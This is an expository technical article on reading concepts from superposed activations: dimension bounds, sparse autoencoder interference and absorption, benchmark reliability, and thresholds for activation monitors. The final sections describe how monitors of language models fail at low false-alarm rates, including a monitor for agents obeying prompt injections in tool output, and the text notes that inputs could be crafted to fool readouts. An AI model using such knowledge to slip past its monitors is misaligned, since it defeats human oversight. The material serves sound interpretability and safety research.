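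Two different lists of at most k concepts collide if they give the same activation. Subtracting one list from the other then leaves at most 2k concepts whose directions, weighted by their strengths, cancel to zero. If no 2k directions can cancel, only one list of at most k concepts can explain a given activation. In two dimensions with k = 2, any three directions can cancel, so collisions are unavoidable unless something else is known about the strengths. In 4,096 dimensions, random directions allow no exact collision for k up to 2,048.

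Uniqueness alone doesn't make the search fast or resistant to noise. The usual guarantee of both requires the restricted isometry property, a stronger condition under which the activation from any combination of up to 2k concepts has roughly the same length as the list of their strengths. Two sparse lists that differ a lot then always produce activations that differ a lot.

### How many dimensions each method needs

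Garg and colleagues prove that a layer with width of order k² log N is enough for one fixed set of probes to read each of N concepts to within an error ε, whichever k concepts are active and whatever their strengths between −1 and 1. The constant factor in this width depends on ε.

The proof uses the simplest readout, the dot product. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active concepts contribute at most k × ε/k = ε to any reading. Random directions satisfy this once d reaches about

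$$d \approx \frac{4k^2 \ln N}{\epsilon^2}$$

For a fixed number of active concepts, N can therefore grow exponentially with d.

They also prove that any choice of directions and probes needs a width at least of order (k²/log k) log(N/k), which is close to the sufficient width. The proof uses VᵀW, the table of every probe's response to every concept, because probes can cancel overlaps, so showing that some directions must overlap is not enough. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank, but the rank of VᵀW is at most d. If d is too small, every group of N/(4k + 1) concepts (748 in the running example, for k = 100) therefore contains a pair in which one concept disturbs the other's probe by more than ε/k. By Turán's theorem about networks of connected points, there are then so many such pairs that some probe responds this strongly to at least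 2k other concepts. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and activating those k concepts together shifts the probe's reading by more than ε.

A bias and a cut-off don't change this order. An increasing activation function preserves the order of readings, so if a threshold separates present from absent after the function, another threshold would have separated them before it. The cut-off in the one-dimensional example helped because it is usually right, but it still fails when both concepts are present.

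Sparse search needs much less width. For suitable random directions, a width of order k log(N/k) is enough for basis pursuit to recover every combination of k of the N concepts exactly.

The difference between k² and k comes from how fast the risk of failure falls as the layer's width d grows. There are roughly e^(k ln(N/k)) possible combinations of k concepts out of N, and all of them have to work. For a given combination, the chance that random directions distort lengths badly falls exponentially in d, so d has to be proportional to k ln(N/k). The chance that cross-talk spoils a linear reading falls exponentially only in d/k, so d has to be proportional to k² ln(N/k).

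A guarantee for just one combination is much cheaper. Vompa proves that if the active concepts are fixed without regard to the directions, and the directions are random, all N dot-product readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

if the activation contains no noise. The table gives the widths for k = 100 and N = 300,000. The last column includes constants, for ε = 0.5 and, in Vompa's formula, δ = 0.01.

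| Guarantee | Order | Constants omitted | Constants included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, every combination: enough | k² ln N | 126,000 | 2 million |
| Linear readout, every combination: necessary | (k²/ln k) ln(N/k) | 17,400 | not known |
| Linear readout, one combination fixed in advance | k ln N | 1,260 | 14,300 |
| Sparse search, every combination | k ln(N/k) | 800 | about 1,600, from experiments |

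The constants matter a great deal. The guarantee is useless at these numbers because its sufficient width of 2 million is larger than N, and 300,000 dimensions would already give each concept its own orthogonal direction. Barin-Pacela and colleagues put a million concepts and k = 100 into the same formulas without constants. They get about 920 dimensions for search and 20,000 for linear reading, and conclude that a layer of 4,096 is comfortably wide enough for search and far too narrow for linear reading. Which figure is larger is informative, but neither is an actual requirement, because the constants are left out.

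The necessary width for reading strengths is proved only when the error ε is larger than k^1.5 times the square root of 5/N. With N = 300,000 and ε below one half, this allows at most 24 active concepts. Garg and colleagues state a separate version for deciding whether concepts are present or absent. Its condition is weaker, requiring k to be less than the square root of N (about 548 here), so it covers 100 active concepts.

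The figure of 1,600 dimensions for sparse search comes from experiments in which Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of dimensions used to represent artificial concepts. Recovery began to succeed at about 2k ln(N/k) dimensions. If the factor of 2 also held in the running example, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for nearly 300 active concepts, though this extrapolates from much smaller problems.

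### Worst case and typical case

With 4,096 dimensions and random directions, the worst overlap is about 0.105, so adding up pairwise overlaps guarantees readings within 0.5 of their true values for at most four active concepts. Vompa's bound allows 28 active concepts if all 300,000 readings have to be right for one combination fixed in advance. If only one concept's reading has to be right, 100 concepts can be active. The √(k/d) estimate then gives a typical error of 0.156, and the error exceeds 0.5 only about 0.14% of the time.

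These figures measure different things. In the worst case, someone who knows the directions picks the active concepts so that all their overlaps have the same sign, and the cross-talk grows in proportion to k instead of √k. Such combinations are a tiny fraction of the 10³⁹⁰ combinations.

The typical error matters for screening ordinary text for a concept or estimating how often it occurs. The worst-case error matters if someone might write inputs to fool the readout, or if a researcher claims that a reading is always low when the concept is absent. For the network's own later layers, the relevant error is probably somewhere between the two, since they only have to handle the combinations of concepts that occur in text.

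These estimates also assume that the active concepts are unrelated to the one being read, and real text doesn't fit that assumption. Suppose an English article about Paris activates ten concepts that each overlap "is in French" by 0.05. Together they add 0.5 to the reading for "is in French", more than three times the standard deviation. If a network places related concepts close together, as the word-record network of Prieto and colleagues did, an average over random combinations will underestimate the error for the inputs most likely to cause confusion.

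### What sparse search costs

One dot product takes 4,096 multiplications, and computing it for all 300,000 concepts takes about 1.2 billion. Matching pursuit repeats this for every concept it adds, so finding 100 concepts takes about 120 billion multiplications for a single activation. A researcher who wants to read one concept in each of a million activations can therefore compute the dot products but probably can't run the search. The search also needs a stopping rule. Vompa points out that stopping after k steps, where k is the number of active concepts, is ideal only if each step finds one new, correct concept, and k is usually unknown.

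Other methods don't need one step per concept. Iterative hard thresholding starts with a guess at the strengths. In each round, it uses the unexplained part of the activation to correct all the strengths together, then keeps only the largest k. The number of rounds doesn't depend on k, but the method needs an estimate of k. The best method depends on the strengths. Matching pursuit does well when a few concepts are much stronger than the rest, because it can remove the strong ones before looking for the weak ones.

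Meeting the assumptions is harder than doing the computation. The activation has to be a sum of the listed directions plus a small remainder. If the directions also satisfy the restricted isometry property, the error in the recovered strengths is at most proportional to the size of the remainder. Nobody can verify that property directly for 300,000 directions, because that would mean checking every group of 2k concepts. Random directions have it with high probability, but trained directions are not random, and a single pair of concepts with the same direction breaks it.

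The list of concepts also has to be complete. Suppose "is a legal contract" is missing from the list in the three-concept example, and the input is an English contract that mentions a dog. The contract and dog concepts both have strength 1, so the activation is (−0.2, 1.4). A search over the remaining two concepts wrongly explains this activation as French at strength 1.67 plus dog at strength 2.33, leaving no remainder. In 4,096 dimensions, an exact but false explanation would usually need a very large number of concepts, so a missing direction is more likely to leave an unexplained remainder or produce an implausibly long list.

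## Reading concepts when the directions must be learned

In a real network, a researcher has to work out the 300,000 directions from the network's activations, but can collect as many activations as they like. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and a way to read them at the same time, so an error in one can cause errors in the other.

### How a sparse autoencoder reads an activation

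The encoder turns an activation into one reading per dictionary entry, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those readings. Write u_i for the direction of entry i, v_i for the vector that the encoder uses to read it, and b_i for its bias, a learned constant. The standard design computes

$$z_i = \max(0,\; v_i \cdot x + b_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, u_i$$

where c is another learned constant. The number before the cut-off is the entry's score. The bias is usually negative, so only a large enough score makes the entry active.

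Training adjusts all of these to minimise the following loss over a large sample of activations:

$$|x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term favors accurate reconstruction, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. The formula assumes every u_i has length 1. Templeton and colleagues allowed other lengths and multiplied each reading in the penalty by the length of its direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the readings and lengthening the directions. Each of their three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

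Other designs control sparsity differently. TopK keeps the k highest scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can have more active entries than others. JumpReLU gives each entry its own threshold and leaves scores above it unchanged. Matryoshka autoencoders contain nested dictionaries, and the smallest must rebuild the activation without using the rest.

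One pass through the encoder uses as much compute as taking the dot product with every direction, which is about a hundredth of what matching pursuit needs to find 100 concepts. But the encoder has to use one fixed formula for every combination of concepts.

### Where overlap enters

Suppose the dictionary has the correct directions from the first example, (1, 0) for "is in French" and (0.6, 0.8) for "is a legal contract", and the encoder uses the same vectors. An English contract at strength 3 has a French score of 1.8, so the French entry stays inactive only if its bias is −1.8 or lower. With a bias of −1.8, the French contract from that example has a French reading of 2.6 − 1.8 = 0.8 instead of the correct strength of 2, and a text with only French active, at strength 1.5, has a French reading of 0.

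Overlap therefore affects both which entries are active and how large their readings are. The bias reduces errors in which entries are active but increases errors in the size of their readings. Shi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in toy models, where a non-linear decoder suppresses small interference but also shrinks the values that should be there.

JumpReLU avoids the shrinking. With a threshold of 1.8, it leaves the French entry inactive on the English contract and gives it a value of 2.6 on the French one, which still includes 0.6 of cross-talk. With TopK, no single k works for both contracts. Setting k = 1 gives the right entry on the English contract but drops the contract entry on the French one, where French scores 2.6 and contract scores 2.2. Setting k = 2 keeps both entries on the French contract but wrongly activates French on the English one.

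### Effective interference

Inside the decoder, the overlap between two entries matters only when both are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define a measure that depends on how the entries are used as well as on their directions. The effective interference between entries i and j is

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij} \times \pi_{ij} \times M_{ij}$$

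where ρ is their overlap, π is the share of activations on which both are active, and M is the average product of their two readings on those activations.

The formula comes from the squared length of the rebuilt activation. If we leave out the constant c, this squared length is the sum of every entry's squared reading plus, for every ordered pair of different entries, the product of their readings and their overlap. The pair terms, averaged over the data, add up to the sum of the effective interferences. A pair's effective interference is positive when the two contributions reinforce each other, which Costa and Tolooshams call constructive, and negative when they partly cancel.

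The table gives three invented pairs.

| Pair | Overlap | Both active | Average product of readings | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is in Finnish" and "is in Estonian" | 0.6 | 1 token in a million | 4 | 0.0000024 |
| "Is in French" and "is formal" | 0.05 | 1 token in 100 | 4 | 0.002 |
| "Is in French" and "is a song lyric" | 0.05 | 1 token in 10,000 | 400 | 0.002 |

The Finnish–Estonian overlap is twelve times as large as either of the other two, but its effective interference is about 800 times smaller because hardly any text is in both languages. The two French pairs have equal effective interference but create different problems for a reader. When the French and formal readings are both 2, being formal adds only 0.1 to the French score. When the French and lyric readings are both 20, being a lyric adds 1, which could easily push the French score over its threshold.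 Costa and Tolooshams also define an interference profile, which distinguishes such cases by listing the three factors separately for each pair.

The Finnish–Estonian overlap is harmless only if the encoder keeps the wrong entry inactive. A researcher who reads the Estonian concept with a plain dot product will still get 1.2 on a text where Finnish has strength 2. Effective interference describes how the autoencoder's entries combine, so it can't replace cross-talk estimates for other readouts. Positive effective interference also doesn't mean that the rebuilt activation is more accurate.

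Most pairs of dictionary entries rarely interact. With 16,384 entries and 40 active per token, each token activates 780 of the 134 million pairs, so the average pair is active together about once every 172,000 tokens.

### Four ways an encoder copes

When an entry is active, its reading equals its score. If the activation is the sum of the active entries' contributions plus a remainder e (with the constant c already subtracted), the reading has to satisfy

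$$z_i = (v_i \cdot u_i)\, z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot u_j)\, z_j + b_i + v_i \cdot e$$

The sum is the cross-talk from the other active entries, and something has to cancel it or make it zero. Costa and Tolooshams start with a tightly restricted encoder, in which v_i equals u_i and has length 1, and there is no bias. They then remove one restriction at a time.

The restricted encoder can only make the directions orthogonal. For two active entries, Costa and Tolooshams prove that one small training step of size η multiplies their overlap by approximately

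$$1 - 2\eta\, |z_i u_i - z_j u_j|^2$$

This pressure exists only on activations where both entries are active, so training pushes apart entries that are often active together. The entries for Finnish and Estonian can keep their overlap of 0.6 because they rarely occur together.

A bias can cancel the average cross-talk. Suppose half of all French texts are contracts, with French at strength 2 and contract at strength 1, and the two directions overlap by 0.6. The average cross-talk on French texts is 0.3, so the best bias is −0.3. The reading for French is then 2.3 in contracts and 1.7 in other French texts, instead of 2.6 and 2. The average is correct, but every reading is off by 0.3.

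The encoder can also change the length of v_i, which Costa and Tolooshams call its gain. The best gain is 1 divided by (1 + average cross-talk / average reading), here 1/1.15, or 0.87. The reading for French is then 2.26 in contracts and 1.74 elsewhere, nearly the same as with the bias.

If v_i can point in a different direction from u_i, the encoder can cancel the overlap, as the cat probe did for "happy", and the dictionary directions don't have to move. For example, the vector (1, −0.75) gives a French reading of exactly 2 in both kinds of text. However, the ideal vector depends on which other entries are active, and the encoder has only one vector per entry, so that vector has to be a compromise.

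### Measurements on Pythia-160M

Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 768 dimensions. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 entries on 200 million tokens, aiming for 40 active entries per token. The table shows the share of variance that the autoencoders failed to explain on 2 million other tokens.

| Encoder | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
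|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same directions as the dictionary, no bias | 11.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| With a bias | 8.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| With a gain | 9.1% | 9.2% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| With a gain and a bias | 8.5% | 8.4% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| Separate directions, no bias | 8.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

A bias alone recovers most of the accuracy that the restricted encoder loses. The JumpReLU column is not quite comparable with the others because the JumpReLU autoencoders averaged about 45 active entries.

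The learned biases were close to the formula's predictions, with an average gap of 0.04 to 0.05 for TopK and BatchTopK and 0.11 to 0.14 for the other two designs. The gains followed their formula about equally well. During training, the total squared overlap in the dictionary rose, while the total squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Training thus reduced the overlaps between entries that were active together.

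With separate encoder directions, entries that were often strongly active together tended to have positive overlaps, but each entry's encoder vector stayed nearly orthogonal to the other's direction. The absolute values of the interference terms summed to 40–50% of the squared length of the rebuilt activation, and 15–25% remained after positive and negative terms cancelled. A large overlap between two dictionary entries is therefore weak evidence that their readings contaminate each other. Contamination can be checked with v_i · u_j, the response of entry i's encoder vector to entry j's direction.

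These results also weaken claims about a network's geometry that rest on dictionary overlaps. All the autoencoders in the table learned from the same layer of the same model, yet their overlaps varied with the freedom of the encoder. A researcher should check that the overlap between two entries persists with a different encoder before interpreting it as a fact about the network. Most of the comparisons used one training seed, although autoencoders that other researchers released for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B showed similar patterns.

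### Merged and absorbed concepts

So far the dictionary directions have been correct or at least fixed. Learned directions can be wrong, because training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and a dictionary can sometimes do better on both by misrepresenting the concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists two such errors, hedging and absorption, among the known limitations of sparse autoencoders.

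Hedging occurs when a dictionary is too small and concepts are correlated. Suppose "is in French" and "mentions Paris" have orthogonal directions and strength 1 when present. Half of all French texts mention Paris, and almost no other texts do. If the dictionary has only one entry for both concepts and that entry points along the French direction, the average squared error on French texts is 0.5. The best single direction has an overlap of 0.85 with the French direction and 0.53 with the Paris direction, and reduces the error to 0.19.

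The merged entry reads 0.85 on a French text without Paris, 1.38 on one with it, and 0.53 on a rare English text about Paris. The autoencoder created the overlap between the entry and the Paris direction, even though the overlap looks like crowding in the network. If Paris came up equally often in texts of every language, tilting the entry toward Paris would not help, because the decoder's constant could supply the average amount of Paris.

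A larger dictionary should reduce hedging, although training can leave extra entries unused. In the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, the share of entries that never became active rose from 2% with 1 million entries to 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million.

Absorption can happen even when the dictionary has enough entries for every concept. Suppose the network represents "mentions an animal" along (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the animal is a dog, so a text about a dog has the activation (1, 1). A faithful dictionary has one entry for each direction. It needs two active entries to rebuild the dog activation, with readings that add up to 2. Another dictionary keeps the animal entry but replaces the dog entry with (0.71, 0.71). It rebuilds the same activation exactly with one active entry, whose reading is 1.41.

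The sparsity penalty therefore favours the second dictionary. A separate encoder can produce the required scores by using the vector (1, −1) for the animal entry, which then scores 1 on other animals and 0 on dogs. A researcher who uses that entry to detect mentions of animals will miss every dog, because the dog entry has absorbed that part of the general concept.

Overlap and effective interference are poor tests for absorption. The animal and dog entries overlap by 0.71, but the hierarchical geometry of Park and colleagues gives the same overlap when the extra part is as long as the parent vector. The two entries' effective interference is zero because they are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge that identifying absorption takes other evidence. A direct check is to run the animal entry on texts about many kinds of animal and look for kinds on which it is always inactive.

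### The sparsity setting

A poor choice for the number of active entries can also produce wrong directions. If the number is too low, one entry has to cover several concepts that are present together. If it is too high, the autoencoder can use the spare entries to fit fragments of concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders at two settings on SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark with known concept directions. The table shows the average cosine between the true directions and the best-matching learned ones.

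| Design | 20 active entries | 100 active entries |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

For TopK, the share of variance explained rose only from 90% to 95%, even though the directions changed a lot. In a real network, the correct number of active concepts is unknown, and reconstruction accuracy can't be used to find it because allowing more active entries nearly always improves accuracy. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss at one fixed value of λ as a proxy for dictionary quality, but had little confidence that this value was optimal.

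### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Costa and Tolooshams also trained the same autoencoders on Pythia-160M three times, with different random starting weights and a different token order each time. For each entry in one dictionary, they found the most similar entry in another.

| Design | Average cosine with best match | Entries with a match above 0.9 | Entries with a match above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
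| JumpReLU | 0.71 | 24.8% | 61.1% |
| TopK | 0.55 | 8.9% | 31.2% |
| BatchTopK | 0.44 | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Matryoshka | 0.43 | 3.1% | 15.8% |

Two sets of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would have an average best-match cosine similarity of about 0.14, so the dictionaries match much more closely than expected by chance. Still, in every design, at least three quarters of the entries had no match with a similarity above 0.9.

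The network was the same each time, so the differences come from the autoencoders. Some of these differences may be harmless, since two dictionaries could contain different but correct selections if the layer represents far more than 16,384 concepts. The dictionaries could also have merged or divided the concepts differently, in which case many entries would be wrong. An entry that reappears under several seeds is more likely to represent a real concept than one that doesn't, though errors from hedging and absorption can also recur.

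The overall patterns of overlap and effective interference were stable across seeds. Claims about a whole dictionary can therefore be more reliable than claims about one of its entries.

### Autoencoders with random directions

Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so researchers judge a dictionary by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether those scores depend on the directions being correct.

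The first experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 random concept directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 concepts active at once. When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK found 99.9% of the directions. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them for the most common concepts.

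This layer is very crowded, with an estimated cross-talk √(k/d) of 0.45, against 0.156 in the running example. By the rule of thumb from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, even a sparse search with the true directions would need about 200 dimensions. The problem may therefore be less severe in a wide layer than the low recovery suggests, but the test shows that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance even when most of its directions are wrong.

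They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 entries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values, the second kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and the third kept its encoder vectors fixed at random values. The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active entries.

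| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the single best entry detects a labelled concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing gives 0.5. The editing test changes one attribute of a subject by swapping its readings, for instance so that the model places Paris in Japan, and checks that other attributes, such as the language people speak in Paris, stay the same. The score averages the two results.

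A fourth score measures interpretability. A language model writes a description of an entry from the texts that activate it most strongly, and a second model uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the entry. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88.

### What the close scores imply

A high score on these tests is not enough to show that a dictionary contains the network's own concept directions, because a dictionary that can't contain them scores nearly as well. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting points. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations and say explicitly that it is not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

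The result is weaker than "random directions do as well", because the constrained dictionary can still learn a good deal. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to give it an overlap of about 0.6 with a concept. Two random directions in this layer typically overlap by 0.02. With a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows an overlap of about 0.31, variance explained fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68, while probing accuracy was 0.64.

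The limits on the dictionary also still allowed the encoder to learn. Readings come from the encoder, so an entry can detect French accurately even if its dictionary direction is far from the network's direction for French. Interpretability and probing scores mostly depend on when an entry is active, and a trained encoder can do well on both. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30% of the entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The random-encoder comparison is more relevant for a researcher who only wants to detect concepts.

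The fully trained autoencoders were usually better, too. In 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, they explained significantly more variance every time, and they were significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three seeds per comparison, some of the remaining differences may be real but too small to detect.

The editing score seems uninformative in two of the three layers. An edit that does nothing leaves all the other attributes intact, so it should score about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one deliberately limited autoencoder that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, and the fully trained version scored 0.527. The test barely separates these two, so similar scores in those layers don't show that random and learned directions are equally good.

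Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reaches a compatible conclusion about SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Two of its scores, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed several checks at their usual settings, and Chanin recommends against using them. The others varied more between repeated runs on the same autoencoder, and distinguished less well between autoencoders, than researchers had assumed. The audit included 35 autoencoders trained on artificial data with known directions, along with damaged versions and one perfect autoencoder built from the true directions. If a score is this noisy, a tie between trained and random directions may be due to the noise rather than to equally good dictionaries.

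Korznikov and colleagues probed with the best five entries instead of one, in case groups of entries represent concepts even if single entries don't. The best handicapped version was still only 3–8% behind. They add that researchers usually label and edit entries one at a time, which success as a group would not justify.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used a different control, training autoencoders on Pythia models with randomised weights. In many settings, the interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for the trained models. Clear descriptions can therefore come from patterns in the text alone. However, the leverage comparison of Borobia and colleagues did distinguish a trained model from its random copy.

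A score should therefore come with the scores of the handicapped versions and of an autoencoder trained on a random network. If a dictionary scores 0.72 on probing and the best handicapped version scores 0.69, the learned directions account for at most 0.03 of the score. For comparison, the standard deviation across seeds for the trained version was 0.026.

### Penalising overlap

Absorption produces overlapping entries, so one remedy is to add a penalty for overlap to the training loss. Some of the researchers behind the random-direction test proposed such a design, OrtSAE, in 2025. In the dog example, absorption reduces the total reading from 2 to 1.41, which lowers the loss by 0.59λ on every text that mentions a dog. A penalty of μ times the squared overlap adds 0.5μ to the loss of the dictionary with absorption. The faithful dictionary then has the lower loss whenever μ is greater than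 about 1.2λ times the share of texts that mention a dog, so a small penalty is enough for a rare concept.

The same penalty causes errors when the network's own directions overlap. If the network's directions for "is in French" and "is a legal contract" overlap by 0.6, the penalty pushes the learned directions apart and makes both less accurate. It would also pull "December" away from "Christmas" in a network like that of Prieto and colleagues, where that overlap is useful. With 16,384 entries in 768 dimensions, the typical overlap can't fall below 0.035, no matter how strong the penalty is.

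In the Pythia measurements, the restricted encoder pushes co-active entries toward orthogonality. With TopK, it left 11.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.3% for the encoder with separate directions. This shows that an autoencoder reconstructs less accurately when orthogonality is its only way to handle cross-talk, although the measurements did not test a penalty.

A penalty on all overlaps also applies equally to every pair, whether or not the two entries are active together. It penalizes Finnish and Estonian for their overlap of 0.6, although they almost never occur together, and barely penalizes French and formality, which occur together very often. Weighting each overlap by how often and how strongly both entries are active would focus the penalty on the pairs that interact. But the weighted penalty would miss absorption, because the animal and dog entries are never active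 together.

Matryoshka autoencoders address absorption without penalising overlap. Their smallest dictionary must reconstruct every activation on its own, so if it contains the animal entry but not the dog entry, the animal entry has to be active on dogs. In the Pythia experiments, Matryoshka autoencoders left slightly more variance unexplained than TopK, and their dictionaries agreed least across seeds.

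Another approach keeps the same dictionary but changes the encoder. An encoder based on matching pursuit removes most of the cross-talk from entries it has already found, but it needs a separate step for each active entry.

Each of these methods changes the overlaps that a researcher later measures, so low overlap in a dictionary trained with a penalty is not evidence that the concepts overlap little in the network itself.

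## Setting a threshold and testing a reading

Most people who use a reading want to know whether the concept is present, so they compare the reading with a threshold. If concepts have strength 1 when present, the obvious threshold is 0.5, halfway between the average readings for absent and present concepts. How often this rule is wrong depends on the spread of the cross-talk, which is √(k/d) for a plain dot product.

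### False readings across a whole layer

With 100 active concepts, the spread in the running example is 0.156, so an absent concept reads above 0.5 about once in 1,450 tries. A threshold of 0.5 therefore works very well for testing a single concept. But the layer has 299,900 absent concepts. A researcher who tests every concept on one activation gets about 206 false readings along with the 100 true ones, so about two thirds of the concepts on the resulting list are absent.

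The table gives the expected number of errors per activation when a researcher tests all 300,000 concepts.

| Active concepts | False readings, threshold 0.5 | Missed concepts, threshold 0.5 | False readings, threshold 0.7 | Missed concepts, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 206 | 0.07 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 3,550 | 2.3 | 230 | 17 |

Going from 50 active concepts to 100 widens the spread by only 41%, but it multiplies the number of false readings at a threshold of 0.5 by more than 200, because the tail of a normal curve falls steeply. For the same reason, a higher threshold is effective. With 100 active concepts, raising it to 0.7 removes about 205 false readings and loses fewer than 3 true ones.

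The total number of errors is smallest at the value where a reading is equally likely to come from an absent concept or a present one. For unit strengths this is about

$$t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{d}\,\ln\frac{N}{k}$$

The second term accounts for absent concepts greatly outnumbering present ones. With it, the threshold is 0.61 for 50 active concepts, 0.70 for 100 and 0.86 for 200. With 200 active concepts, the 0.86 threshold still gives about 15 false positives per activation and misses about a quarter of the concepts present. No single threshold makes dot products a reliable way to list the concepts active in that layer.

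These figures assume that the concepts' directions are random, that active concepts all have strength 1 and are unrelated to each other, and that the activation contains nothing else. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real activations.

### One strong concept

Suppose one of the 100 active concepts has strength 10 and the other 99 have strength 1. The strong concept's nearest neighbour typically overlaps with it by 0.074. If the overlap is positive, the strong concept alone adds 0.74 to the neighbour's reading, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7. About 205 concepts overlap with the strong one by more than +0.05, so their readings would exceed 0.5 even without other cross-talk. The squared strengths add up to 199 instead of 100, which raises the expected number of false readings at 0.5 from 206 to about 3,500.

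A researcher could raise the threshold whenever the activation is unusually long. The threshold would have to be 0.99 to get back to about one false reading, and the rule would then miss nearly half of the concepts at strength 1.

Errors caused by a strong concept also repeat across texts, because its neighbours read high every time it is active. If "is in French" is often strong and "mentions cheese" happens to be its neighbour, counting high cheese readings will make French texts seem to mention cheese unusually often. Subtracting the strong concept's contribution before reading the others, as matching pursuit does, avoids this. When many weak concepts cause the cross-talk instead, an absent concept reads high on one text and low on the next, so averaging over texts removes most of the error.

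### Rare concepts

Someone who monitors a single concept has one chance of error per activation rather than 299,900, but those chances add up over many activations. Suppose the monitor reads 10 million activations, each with 100 active concepts, and the monitored concept is present in one activation in 100,000, or 100 in total.

| Threshold | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
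|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 6,870 | 1.4% |
| 0.7 | 97 | 37 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 90 | 1.5 | 98% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises a false alarm in fewer than one in a thousand cases where the concept is absent, yet almost all its alarms are false because the concept is so rarely present. Medical screening for rare diseases has the same base-rate problem. In this idealised layer, a higher threshold solves it with few missed detections, because the normal curve has a thin tail. The false alarms of real probes fall off much more slowly as the threshold rises, partly because some texts contain strong or related concepts.

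A monitor usually reads many positions and raises an alarm if any of them passes the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of the text. At a threshold of 0.5, a text of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm about half the time if its positions were independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the general rule. If each of n readings has a false-alarm rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ when the readings are independent, and otherwise lies between p and np. A 5% rate per reading becomes 40% over ten independent readings.

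### False-alarm rates of real monitors

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. In the running example with 100 active concepts, the AUROC for a typical concept is 0.999997, but if every concept is tested at a threshold of 0.5, two thirds of the concepts detected are not active. AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on any threshold, so it can't be used to work out how many alarms will be false.

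Gao tested monitors for language models at fixed limits on false alarms. One monitor, which used activations and text features to detect high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957. With its threshold set to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught 64% of the true cases. A monitor using text features alone caught 38%, so the activations helped. Another monitor, meant to predict whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. For the same task, thresholds chosen to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. This test had two fewer positive cases than the minimum Gao had set in advance, and it covered only one 7-billion-parameter agent.

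Setting a strict threshold takes a lot of data. A simple method is to collect m independent texts without the concept and use the highest reading among them as the threshold. The chance that all m readings fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^m, which drops below 5% at m = 59. With 59 texts, a researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Certifying a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes 299 texts. In the running example, a threshold of 0.7 has a false-alarm rate of about 4 in a million, which would take about 800,000 texts to certify. Readings from several positions in one text don't count as independent.

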